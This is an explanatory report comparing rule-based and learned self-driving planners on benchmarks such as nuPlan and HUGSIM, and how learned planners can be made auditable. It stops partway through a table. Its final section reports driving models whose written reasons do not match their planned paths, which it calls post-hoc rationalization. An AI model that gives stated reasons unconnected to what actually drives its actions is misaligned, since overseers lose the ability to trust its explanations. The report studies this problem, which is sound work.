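The closed-loop score for a scene usually drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives against the traffic or fails to make progress. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of four measures: time to collision, progress compared with the human driver, respect for the speed limit, and comfort. If a car earns 1, 0.8, 1 and 0.6 on these, and we weight them equally for simplicity, its score is 3.4 ÷ 4 = 0.85, or 85 out of 100.

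A planner's overall score is its average across all scenes. Val14, the usual set of ordinary scenes, has 1,118 scenes of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian. About 11 complete failures therefore lower a planner's Val14 score by one point. Researchers chose the scenes in Test14-hard because PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, did badly in them. interPlan has 80 scenes with unusual difficulties added by hand, such as crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians.

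Dauner and colleagues also found that how well a planner predicts a human driver's path is a poor measure of how well it drives. They trained a small network, PDM-Open, that scored 86 for prediction, higher than any other planner they tested. It scored only 50 to 54 for driving, because small errors built up until the car left the road. A simple rule-based planner scored 38 for prediction and 76 to 77 for driving.

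### PDM-Closed step by step

That simple planner is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the vehicle ahead that researchers published in 2000:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (s* ÷ s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap the car should keep. The maximum acceleration is a, and δ sets how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed.

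Suppose a car follows a van at 10 m/s with a target speed of 12.5 m/s, and that a is 1 m/s², δ is 4 and s* is 15 m. If the gap is 10 m, the speed term is 0.8⁴ = 0.41 and the gap term is 1.5² = 2.25. The result is 1 − 0.41 − 2.25 = −1.66, so the car brakes at about 1.7 m/s². If the gap is 60 m, the gap term falls to 0.06 and the car speeds up at about 0.5 m/s².

PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues designed, uses this formula to generate candidates and then chooses among them:

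1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line.
2. It forecasts where everyone else will be by assuming that they keep their current speed and direction.
3. It applies the IDM formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three positions: on the centre line, 1 m to the left and 1 m to the right. This gives 15 candidate paths, each four seconds long.
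4. It simulates how the car would actually move along each path, including steering errors.
5. It scores each simulated path for following traffic rules, making progress and staying comfortable.
6. It picks the path with the highest score. If it expects even that path to end in a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop instead.

An auditor with a log of the 15 scores could see which path scored highest and why the others scored lower. On Val14, PDM-Closed scored 92 with reactive traffic and 93 with non-reactive traffic, while the best learned planner in the study scored 72 and 73. PDM-Closed's score with reactive traffic fell to 89 when only the sideways positions were removed, 88 when only the choice of speeds was removed, and 86 when only the forecast was removed.

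A rule-based planner combined with a neural network won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The network changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's steering controller ignores, so the rules alone determined how the car drove. The network was added because the competition also rewarded predicting the human driver's path.

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, which is an obvious weakness. If a delivery van blocks the road and moving over by a metre isn't enough to get past it, the car will wait until the van moves.

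### Ordinary, hard and unusual scenes

*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule-based planner, RAD, meant to fix this. PDM-Closed searches for its route once, at the start, whereas RAD searches again at every step. RAD also considers neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones, and favours paths that end closer to the destination. When something blocks the way, it reduces the penalties for driving against the traffic or leaving the normal driving area. Some of RAD's candidate paths come from recordings of human drivers, so it isn't entirely handwritten, but it still chooses its path with an explicit formula.

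Among the learned planners, Diffusion Planner imitates human drivers. CaRL learned by reinforcement learning, practising in simulation and receiving rewards for good driving. GIGAFLOW learned by practising in traffic made up of copies of itself. The hybrid planner with the best Val14 scores, from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), chooses between the paths of PDM-Closed and a partly learned planner. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) presents one of the newest learned planners. Dashes mark missing figures.

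| Planner | Type | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, reactive | interPlan, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM alone | Rule-based | 75.6 | 77.3 | 62.3 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| RAD | Rule-based | – | 92.3 | 80.5 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 69.2 | 25 |
| ExecDiffuser | Learned | – | 87.1 | 74.6 | 38 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 to 93.9 | 90.6 to 93.1 | – | – |
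| GIGAFLOW | Learned | – | 93.8 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | Hybrid | 94.3 | 92.9 | 82.0 | – |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 | – | 54 |

On ordinary scenes with reactive traffic, PDM-Closed and RAD beat the two diffusion planners and roughly match CaRL and GIGAFLOW. GIGAFLOW's 1.5-point lead over RAD amounts to about 17 of the 1,118 scenes. Differences this small may not mean much, because some scenes are faulty. Le Large and colleagues judged that no planner could have avoided ten of the 16 collisions that their planner still caused. In five of those ten, the car started in or just before an unavoidable crash. The other five involved phantom or unstable objects in the recordings.

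RAD's largest gain is on interPlan, where it scores 72 compared with PDM-Closed's 42. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many "hard" scenes were hard mainly because PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes. That is plausible, since RAD's additions are simple and the team checked each one on scenes outside the test sets. But interPlan has only 80 scenes, and a planner that is allowed to cross into the oncoming lane has an advantage when it has to get round an obstacle. Combining RAD with LAD, a learned planner that uses a language model, raised the score only from 72 to 74.

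### Textbook planners on learned perception

A planner on a real road has to work with whatever its perception network detects. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested rule-based planners under this condition. The experiment used UniAD, an end-to-end model that produces readable intermediate outputs, including detected objects, forecasts of their movements and a map of the road surface. It kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only the learned planner. The rule-based planners had no detailed map and sent their plans to the same steering controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

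Look combined four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing speed and position along it, making sixteen planners. The best one found its path with hybrid A*, which searches through short arcs that a car can drive. It then chose steering and acceleration for the next three seconds by minimising an explicit penalty for discomfort, poor speed, straying from the path and getting too close to others.

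The test used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds cars that stand still, approach, cross or steer at the self-driving car. Its driving score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by a rating for safety and comfort. Over 436 scenes, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0, and nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher. The best scored 41.8, a gain of 9.8 points with a standard error of 1.4.

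The best of the sixteen combinations overstates how well the textbook methods did overall, since their average score was only about 33.5. But another planner with the same optimisation method scored 41.0, and Look did not tune any of the planners on HUGSIM, so the best result wasn't a single lucky combination.

| Added car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
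| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the self-driving car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

The textbook planner treats most stationary cars as obstacles and steers around them. It hit the stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It had no advantage against cars that steered at it, because its rules relied on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't include the attack.

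Lower speed doesn't seem to explain the textbook planner's advantage over UniAD's planner. The textbook planner started more slowly, but its advantage was smallest (4.0 points) in scenes where it was much slower and largest (14.6 points) where the two planners' speeds were similar.

Swapping planners also helps an auditor find the faulty component. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment doesn't show whether perception or planning was at fault.

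UniAD dates from 2023, and some newer learned models score higher than Look's best planner. On the same 436 scenes, WA-JEPA scored 44.9, although DrivoR, another recent model, scored only 35.3. DriveZero-Scale scored 48.7 and TerraTransfer++ scored 54.7, but these results are less comparable because they come from other versions of the simulator. Look's experiment therefore shows that rules can cope with imperfect perception, but not that they beat the best learned planners. HUGSIM also doesn't check driving direction, so planners aren't penalized for using the oncoming lane.

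### Negotiating with other drivers

A rule-based planner fails most clearly on a benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, by Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026). They argue that Val14 is too easy because a car can do well by staying in its lane and checking for collisions, so they took 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and dense traffic, along with 1,000 random scenes. A planner scores zero unless it reaches its goal without causing a crash or leaving the road.

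They also varied the other drivers. Some followed the IDM formula, while others drove aggressively or cautiously. The table compares PDM-Closed with a policy trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, and with a hybrid that uses PDM-Closed until all its candidates score zero, then switches to the learned policy.

| Planner | Interactive scenes, IDM traffic | Interactive scenes, cautious traffic | Random scenes, IDM traffic |
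|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 8.4 | 63.9 |
| Learned policy | 45.1 | 40.1 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 57.1 | 39.1 | 69.1 |

PDM-Closed did worst around cautious drivers, who tended to yield and block its way. It could not resolve the standoff, whereas the learned policy drove assertively enough to get through. Part of the gap again arises because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and the selection favoured scenes that required a lane change or a turn. Distelzweig and colleagues did not test RAD, so their results don't show how much a better set of rules would help.

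The learned policy rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM drivers, even after very long training. On Val14 it scored 67, compared with 92 for PDM-Closed.

### New cities and unsteady controls

A rule-based planner can score much worse in new places, even though its rules don't depend on training data. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested planners on drone recordings from San Francisco and four German cities, many of them full of pedestrians and cyclists. They converted 1,182 scenes into nuPlan's format and relaxed some scoring thresholds, because the normal ones penalised safe human driving. With non-reactive traffic, the rule-based PDM-Closed fell from 92.8 on Val14 to 48.1. Of the learned planners, Diffusion Planner fell from 89.9 to 37.5 and CaRL from 93.9 to 72.6.

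PDM-Closed mostly failed by not moving. It avoided causing a collision in 89% of scenes, the same share as CaRL, but covered only half the distance that human drivers did, while CaRL covered 83%. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed avoided collisions in 90% of scenes, compared with CaRL's 84%. The overall score doesn't separate failing to move from crashing, because a stationary car can get the same zero as a car that hits a pedestrian. A regulator would want to know which failure occurred, even though stationary cars can also be dangerous, as fatal crashes involving stopped cars on American freeways show.

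Canevaro and colleagues also disturbed the steering and acceleration on Val14, roughly as a crosswind or misaligned wheels might. Under the strongest lasting disturbance, CaRL scored 87, PDM-Closed 70 and Diffusion Planner 53. They suggest CaRL learned to recover from mistakes because it made so many during training.

### Obeying traffic signs

A rule-based planner doesn't necessarily obey traffic rules. IDM, for instance, has a rule for keeping its distance but none for no-entry signs. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich et al., 2026) tested planners on 5,800 scenes involving 34 signs from Russian traffic law. To succeed, a car had to obey the sign and still reach its destination, even in scenes where the shortest route was illegal.

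Standard planners, which had no explicit access to the rules behind the signs, almost always failed. Versions of IDM succeeded in 7.2% to 9.0% of cases and learned planners in 2.9% to 5.9%. When Smirnova and colleagues added explicit constraints, such as braking before a stop line, without changing the underlying planners, success rose to between 64% and 80%. CaRL had the highest rate, up from 2.9% without the constraints.

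Training could also teach a learned planner the rules. After further training on successful drives by the constrained planners, the network PlanT-2 improved from 5.9% to 72.3%. It obeyed the sign in 96.6% of scenes, and most of its remaining failures were crashes or wrong turns. This result weakens the claim that only explicit rules can produce lawful driving, although the network learned from examples that planners with explicit rules had produced. The constrained planners and the retrained network received correct information about the signs, so the experiment did not test whether a car could recognise them.

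### Rules written by a language model

Engineers could cover more situations if rules took less work to write. *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses large language models to write them. One model describes driving tactics in ordinary language, such as changing lanes when the car ahead is too close and the next lane is free. A second turns the tactics into a decision tree in Python code. After a crash in simulation, a third examines the movements that led up to it, identifies whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and proposes a correction before the cycle repeats.

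ADRD uses language models only during development. On the road, the car would run the finished decision tree, which is fast and can be read and edited by an engineer. Zeng and colleagues report that ADRD drove better than reinforcement learning and other language-model methods in highway-env, a simulator that gives the planner simple facts such as the number of lanes and the positions and speeds of vehicles. This is much easier than driving on a city street with uncertain perception, and the result can't be compared with nuPlan scores.

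ADRD reduces the work of writing rules more than the work of checking them. Each crash can add a branch to the tree, and people have trouble judging large rule sets even when each rule is clear. After hundreds of automatic corrections, the tree could be too large for anyone to approve as a whole.

### Are the nuPlan scores a fair comparison?

On nuPlan, PDM-Closed has an advantage over networks that imitate people, because it scores its candidate paths with a formula much like the benchmark's own. Look's textbook planners provide a partial check, because they use their own formulas. The best of them on nuPlan scored 90.4 on Val14 with reactive traffic, less than two points below PDM-Closed, and 79.3 on Test14-hard, about four points above it. But Look had adjusted the weights in those formulas to improve nuPlan scores on other scenes, so the check isn't fully independent.

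The learned planner CaRL has a similar advantage. Canevaro and colleagues point out that its training reward closely matches nuPlan's measures. The large gap on Val14 may therefore depend less on whether planners use rules or learning than on whether they optimize something like the score or imitate human drivers. PDM-Closed, RAD and CaRL, which all score above 90, are in the first group.

Reactive traffic also favours PDM-Closed because the other vehicles follow the same IDM formula that generates its candidates. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that such traffic is unrealistically passive and that non-reactive traffic is unrealistically aggressive. When they replayed the human driver's recorded path, it scored 94 in non-reactive traffic but only 80 in reactive traffic, because the recording can't respond when other vehicles behave differently. PDM-Closed's score of 92 in reactive traffic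 therefore doesn't show that it drives better than a person.

Nobody can convert these scores into crash rates either. In tests by Le Large and colleagues, PDM-Closed caused 25 collisions on Val14, whose 1,118 scenes last less than five hours in total. That is about one collision every 11 minutes. No company could operate a car that crashed so often, but the figure doesn't predict crash rates in ordinary driving, because researchers chose eventful scenes and some of the collisions were unavoidable. Measuring how often a good planner crashes in ordinary use would take far more driving.

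### What robotaxis on the road use

Public documents reveal little about the planners in real vehicles. Waymo's recall report doesn't show which parts of its software are rules. Tesla moved from rules to a neural network in a system that a human driver has to supervise, and nuTonomy's account of its ranked rules dates from 2019. Baidu, which runs robotaxis in China, published a paper in 2018 on a planner that Dauner and colleagues classify as rule-based, but the paper is too old to show what its cars run today.

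None of this lets anyone sort real crashes by planner type. Even if companies disclosed their designs, their cars would differ in sensors, routes, speeds and help from remote workers. A fair road test would need one company to run two planners in otherwise identical cars on the same streets and publish the results.

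## Can a learned planner be made auditable without replacing it?

The methods tested so far can make a learned planner only partly auditable without replacing it. Readable additions to the planner can show an auditor why the car preferred one path to another, or which named concepts its choice depended on, but they don't show why the network produced those paths or concept values.

| Addition to the network | What an auditor can see | What stays hidden |
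|---|---|---|
| Rules that check and choose between paths | Why the software rejected or preferred a path | Why the network proposed that path |
| A layer of named concepts | The concept values behind the choice | What in the scene produced each value |
| Rules or decision trees learned from data | The rules, and which ones a path broke | Why training led to those rules, or where a copied tree departs from the network |
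| A logic solver that sets the manoeuvre | The facts, rules and priorities behind the manoeuvre | How the network turned the manoeuvre into a path |

### Rules that check and choose

Mosaic, the hybrid planner with the best scores on nuPlan's ordinary scenes, leaves its two planners unchanged and makes the choice between them readable. It uses an arbitration graph, a method of choosing between behaviours that researchers first developed for football-playing robots. Le Large and colleagues set it up as follows:

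1. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed and a version of the learned planner FlowDrive each propose a path.
2. A shared check assumes that other road users keep their speed and direction, and rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds.
3. A formula scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the one with the higher score.
4. If the check has rejected both paths, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

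The formula multiplies five numbers between 0 and 1:

score = collision × drivable area × direction × progress gate × performance

As in nuPlan's own score, a zero for collisions, drivable area or direction makes the whole score zero. The progress gate is the path's progress divided by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1, so it penalises paths that barely move. Performance is a weighted average:

performance = (5 × progress + 7 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 14

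Suppose the car is approaching a parked van. PDM-Closed proposes braking behind it, and FlowDrive proposes passing it in the oncoming lane. The values below are invented, and the example uses the same progress figure in both parts of the formula.

| | Brake behind the van | Pass the van |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, drivable area | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Direction | 1 | 0.5 |
| Progress | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Progress gate | 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 | 1 |
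| Time to collision, comfort | 1, 1 | 0.8, 1 |
| Performance | 9.5 ÷ 14 = 0.68 | 12.1 ÷ 14 = 0.86 |
| Score | 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34 | 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.43 |

The car passes. An auditor with these figures can also work out what would have changed the decision. If the braking path's progress had been 0.15 instead of 0.1, it would have scored 0.52 and the car would have stayed behind the van. But the auditor can't tell from the figures why FlowDrive didn't propose a slower pass with more room.

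The formula also decides fewer choices than its role in the design suggests. In 52.6% of time steps, the two paths scored the same and Mosaic took the learned planner's path by default. An auditor can tell from the log that the path in those steps was acceptable, but not that it was better than the alternative.

Le Large and colleagues report that Mosaic reduced the number of collisions the car caused on Val14 from 25 to 16. Their further tests show where the improvement came from:

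| Setup | Collisions caused | Scenes scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive with its original check | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive with the shared check | 15 | 23 |
| Mosaic in full | 16 | 17 |

Either planner alone did about as well as Mosaic once it had the shared check, so combining the planners wasn't what prevented the collisions. The shared check works at every speed and brakes twice as hard as the original checks, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about 4 m/s². Le Large and colleagues changed both at once, so their results don't show which mattered more. Having two planners helped in other ways, since Mosaic failed completely in fewer scenes.

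This is encouraging for auditing because the part that improved safety is a short rule that anyone can read. Readers can also see a weakness in the rule, which assumes that other road users keep their speed and direction. Four of the 16 remaining collisions came from this assumption and from noisy perception data.

Other safety checks are too large to read directly. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used decision trees to explain such a check in a highway simulator. The check blocked any manoeuvre that would bring the car within 20 m of another vehicle. An explanation split into levels was usually more compact than a single tree.

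### A layer of named concepts

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) puts the readable part inside the learned planner. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) built it around an experimental planner from the robotaxi company Motional, as they describe in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

The original planner generates 146 candidate paths, and its last layer scores how closely each one resembles human driving. Kenny and colleagues replaced that layer with two new parts. The first rates each path on eight or ten named concepts, depending on the version, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second scores the path using only those ratings. They trained the first part on labelled scenes and the second on the original planner's choices, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

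The change had little effect on driving. In nuPlan simulations, CW-Net's results differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. But the original planner was itself limited, avoiding collisions in only 81% of cases when it started from a standstill. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a post on Motional's website, Tomov (2026) says the planner was an early version with "notable gaps".

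CW-Net was much worse at recognising concepts. Averaged across concepts, on scenes held back from training, it found 77% of the scenes in which a concept applied (recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (precision). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.31. It was 0.82 for driving slowly and close to zero for cyclists. Zewe, writing for MIT, calls the explanations "accurate", which may be true of how they relate to the planner's choice but not of how they describe the street.

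Kenny and colleagues then put CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver who could see the concept values. Three situations surprised the driver.

The car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the cause. The display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the value fell and the car drove on.

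The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that perception had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive cyclist data, and it had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate safety system had stopped the car by following a simple rule to brake if a collision was imminent.

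The first test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept ratings ran alongside the original scoring layer and did not influence the planner's choice, so its display was a post-hoc explanation. The evidence that the explanation was right comes from moving the car, which may also have changed other things the planner responded to.

### Does a wrong name still explain?

Kenny and colleagues argue that "approaching stopped vehicle" was a faithful explanation even though there was no vehicle, because the planner had wrongly matched the scene to training scenes with that label. The explanation was useful to the driver, who could expect the car to stop there again with or without the cone. But a training label doesn't show what at that spot on the track produced the high value, so an engineer repairing the fault still has to search the part of the network that CW-Net left unchanged.

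A high value also doesn't prove that this concept caused the stop, since the scoring layer uses all the concepts together. With CW-Net, an auditor could test this directly by setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every path and recomputing the 146 scores. If the car would then have driven on, the concept was decisive. The test would need a log of the concept values for all 146 paths, but the driver's display showed only those for the chosen path.

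The concept values can also carry information that their names don't describe, which researchers call leakage. For example, a car might take two paths through the same junction, one at 5 m/s and one at 6 m/s. One version of CW-Net counts anything above 2 m/s as "fast", so both paths may have the same yes-or-no answer for every concept. The scoring layer can still give them different scores if the value for "fast" is 0.91 for the first and 0.93 for the second. That difference might reflect speed, but training could also have made it reflect the distance to the kerb or anything else that helps to predict the original planner's choice.

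*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) warns that when a concept's value also carries other information, a problem called leakage, nobody can read that value as the probability that the concept is present. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), engineers can prevent leakage by training the concepts separately and rounding each value to yes or no before the final step. CW-Net does neither, and with so few concepts, rounding would leave many of its 146 paths tied. Better concept recognition wouldn't necessarily prevent leakage either, because *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that a network can predict concepts accurately and still pass other information through them. None of these papers tested CW-Net, so how much its values leak is unknown.

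In the cyclist test, CW-Net's low reading matched what the planner was doing, but the safety system stopped the car. To explain the stop, an auditor would have needed a log entry from that system, such as "collision imminent: brake". A faithful explanation of the planner can therefore mislead an auditor about why the car acted, unless the records also show which component was in control.

The low reading was also ambiguous, because CW-Net rarely recognised cyclists in testing and a cyclist could in principle have affected the planner's choice through another concept, such as "stop". The driver was right to be more careful, but engineers had to investigate to find the cause.

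### Whether the concepts helped people

Kenny and colleagues also ran two online studies.

In the first, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched videos of the three track tests, once without the concept values and once with them. Each time, they chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour and said how confident they were. With the concept values, eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved, either by switching to the correct reason or by adjusting their confidence in the right direction. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing each video a second time.

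In the second study, 51 participants saw videos with concept values, and a control group of 48 saw the same videos with the car's speed and steering instead. After each video, both groups answered questions about what the car had detected, why it was behaving as it was, and what it would do if something were different. In surprising scenes, the group that saw concept values did better on all three kinds of question, by about 1.3, 1.0 and 0.6 standard deviations.

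In ordinary scenes, the people who saw concepts scored about half a standard deviation lower on understanding why the car behaved as it did, but the difference was not statistically significant. A larger study might find that the display confuses people in these scenes.

These videos came from public roads in Las Vegas, and a human was driving in all of them. CW-Net only ran in the background for safety reasons, and the researchers picked moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's earlier mistakes. The study is good evidence that people can use concept values to reason about a car, but it doesn't show that the values explained real decisions on public roads, because CW-Net made none there.

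### Rules learned from driving data

Mosaic's engineers chose the weights in its formula by hand. In *FLoRA*, Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025) instead learned the rules for choosing between paths from recordings of human drivers. They started with 83 predicates, 63 about the situation and 20 about the planned path. A language model helped them design the predicates, which they checked themselves. Training then determined how to combine the predicates into rules and where to set their thresholds.

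Each predicate has a value between −1 and 1, and a positive value means true. Suppose "within the speed limit" has the values 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 at three moments on a path. The rule "always within the limit" takes the lowest value, −0.1, so the path breaks it. The rule "within the limit at some point" takes the highest, 0.3, so the path satisfies it. The software starts with a weighted mix of such options, and training gradually shifts the weight towards those that fit human driving. At the end, it keeps only the option with the most weight.

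This last step can change whether a path is accepted. If "always" has a weight of 0.7 and "at some point" has 0.3, the mixture gives the path a score of 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.02, so it passes. Under the extracted rule, "always", the path scores −0.1 and fails. An auditor should therefore confirm that the car uses the extracted rules rather than the mixture they came from.

The recordings contained only good driving, so the easiest way for the software to approve every recorded drive was to learn a rule that is always true, such as "the car is in its lane or it isn't". To prevent this, Xiong and colleagues steadily tightened the thresholds and favoured "and" over "or". When they switched off either measure, the software learned only rules that were always true.

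The final set had 124 rules. One of them allows the car to exceed the speed limit only if it overtakes at some point. Human drivers may well behave like this, but many traffic laws make no such exception. A lawyer could find and reject this rule, whereas the same habit in a neural network could go unnoticed. Judging all 124 rules together would be much harder, since people did badly even with short specifications in experiments.

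On Val14 with reactive traffic, the learned rules scored 93, compared with 92 for PDM-Closed's handwritten scoring and 83 for a neural network that scored the same 15 candidate paths. The software received the other cars' recorded movements for the next four seconds, which no real car could have. Like Mosaic's formula, the rules explain only the choice between paths that another planner proposed.

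### Copying a network into a tree

Engineers can also distill a trained network into a decision tree. They record the network's decisions in many situations, then fit a tree that matches those decisions as often as possible. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) did this with 200,000 samples from a network that steered a simulated car among pedestrians.

The value of such a tree depends on how closely it matches the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied a network that controls an electricity grid into a tree with 100 endpoints. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test situations. Agreement rose to 99.9% when they counted the top three actions, but a car can carry out only one. If a tree matched a driving planner equally well and both made ten decisions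 a second, they would disagree about 130 times a minute. Many of those disagreements might be trivial, but an auditor would have to check whether the tree and the planner disagreed on the decision before a crash.

Larger trees can match the network more closely, but they are harder to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with up to 15 levels had about 1,800 branching points and those with up to 20 levels about 4,200, far too many to review as a whole. Shortened versions can mislead. *ReShap* (2026) prints its trees with only three levels for readability, but its figures for how well they match the network apply to the full trees.

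A decision tree distilled from a learned planner can only explain the network's decisions after the fact, unless the tree drives the car itself. The tree then shows exactly how the car makes decisions, but engineers have replaced the learned planner and have to test the car again. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) judged that earlier attempts at distillation left "much to be desired" and trained tree-based planners directly.

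### A solver that sets the manoeuvre

Rules can also act before the network plans a path. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026), a language model reads a list of facts about the scene and writes three to six suggestions as logical rules. A solver combines these with fixed safety rules and resolves conflicts by priority, with emergencies first, then safety precautions, then traffic law and efficiency. It outputs one of nine manoeuvres and one of six speed levels. The network receives this decision as numbers that influence the path's shape and starting speed.

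In their example, a car is travelling at 6.9 m/s when a pedestrian crosses 4.5 m ahead. The software calculates that a collision is 0.89 seconds away, which triggers a safety rule, and the solver returns "yield, speed zero". An auditor can follow every step up to this point.

The decision "speed zero" doesn't establish that the car will stop in time. According to Wei and AbdAlmageed, the network begins braking at about 2 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 6.9 m/s needs 6.9² ÷ (2 × 2) = 11.9 m to stop. To stop within 4.5 m, it would have to brake at about 5.3 m/s². The car may brake harder later, or the pedestrian may move out of the way. But because the network can depart from the solver's decision, an auditor has to check the path as well.

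The language model also writes new rules for each scene, so a regulator can't approve them in advance, and an investigator can review them only if the car has stored them. Writing them took about one second per scene, in which the car in the example would travel 6.9 m. Wei and AbdAlmageed therefore prepared the rules before the test. For a real car, they suggest running the solver, which takes less than 5 milliseconds, at every step and updating the rules less often.

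The system was tested on recorded drives, where the car's plan has no effect on what happens next. The share of planned paths that overlapped another road user was 0.09% for the original network, rose to 0.11% with the addition of a physical model of the car's motion, and fell to 0.075% with the addition of the solver. The test used 150 scenes, or roughly 6,000 moments, so the difference between 0.09% and 0.075% is about one moment. That is too little to support the paper's claim that the design "inherently guarantees collision avoidance", and even a rate of 0.075% contradicts that claim.

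A study of driving questions shows how easily researchers could give the symbolic part of a hybrid too much credit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Scene Graphs to Answers*, tested a system that answers questions such as how many cars are in front, but doesn't drive. The system stores each scene as a graph of objects and their relations. A symbolic program answers the questions it can resolve exactly and passes the rest to a language model. Across 5,916 questions, adding the symbolic program raised accuracy from 75.2% to 80.6% with one language model and from 71.3% to 77.9% with another.

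The largest gains were on counting, where an exact method should help. But accuracy also changed on comparison questions, which the language model answered in both setups. Accuracy on these fell by 2.1 points with the first model and rose by 2.2 points with the second. Wang and colleagues say that these changes can't be credited to the symbolic program and may reflect random variation between runs. The solver's gain of about one moment in 6,000 could also be due to chance, because retraining the same network could produce a difference of that size.

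## When a driving model states its reasons in words, are they the real reasons?

A vision-language-action model writes out a reason before it plans a path, so it produces something readable without an added layer or solver. When researchers changed those reasons in 2026, some models changed their paths based on what the new words meant, while others reacted mostly to whether any words were present. Even Alpamayo 1.5, the model whose words affected its path most, wrote many reasons that did not match its path or the street scene.

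### One model, two outputs

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA produces both:

1. A vision network turns images from several cameras into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The car's recent motion becomes tokens too.
2. A language model takes in these tokens and writes a short reason, such as "Slow down for the red light ahead."
3. A decoder, which is another neural network, produces a path of 64 points, one for each tenth of a second.

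The decoder that plans the car's path receives both the words and the visual information used to generate the words. If x stands for the images and motion, the model draws a text c from p(c | x) and then a path a from p(a | c, x). The path does not have to depend on c. If x already contains everything the decoder needs, training can produce a decoder that plans the same path whatever the words are.

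A model's text can match its planned path even if the text didn't influence the path. Suppose a red light is visible in 50 of 100 scenes, and the model writes "stop" and plans to stop in only those 50. The text and path agree in every scene, but the decoder may have used the light and not the word to plan the stop. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this risk "post-hoc rationalization" in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers.

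Other models connect their text to the planned path differently. AutoVLA writes its text and then continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for movements. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene, but its planner receives a compressed summary of the language model's internal state instead of the text of those answers.

### Three tests on one scene

In an invented example, a car travelling at 8 m/s approaches a parked van with a pedestrian beside it. The model writes "Slow down because a pedestrian may step out" and plans to cover 12 m in the next three seconds instead of 24 m.

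Researchers can compare the stated manoeuvre with the path the model plans. They can keep the images and replace the text with "The road is clear, keep your speed." They can also erase the pedestrian from the images and let the model write a new text and plan a new path. The table shows how three models might respond.

| Distance planned for the next 3 s | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
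| Original scene | 12 m | 12 m | 12 m |
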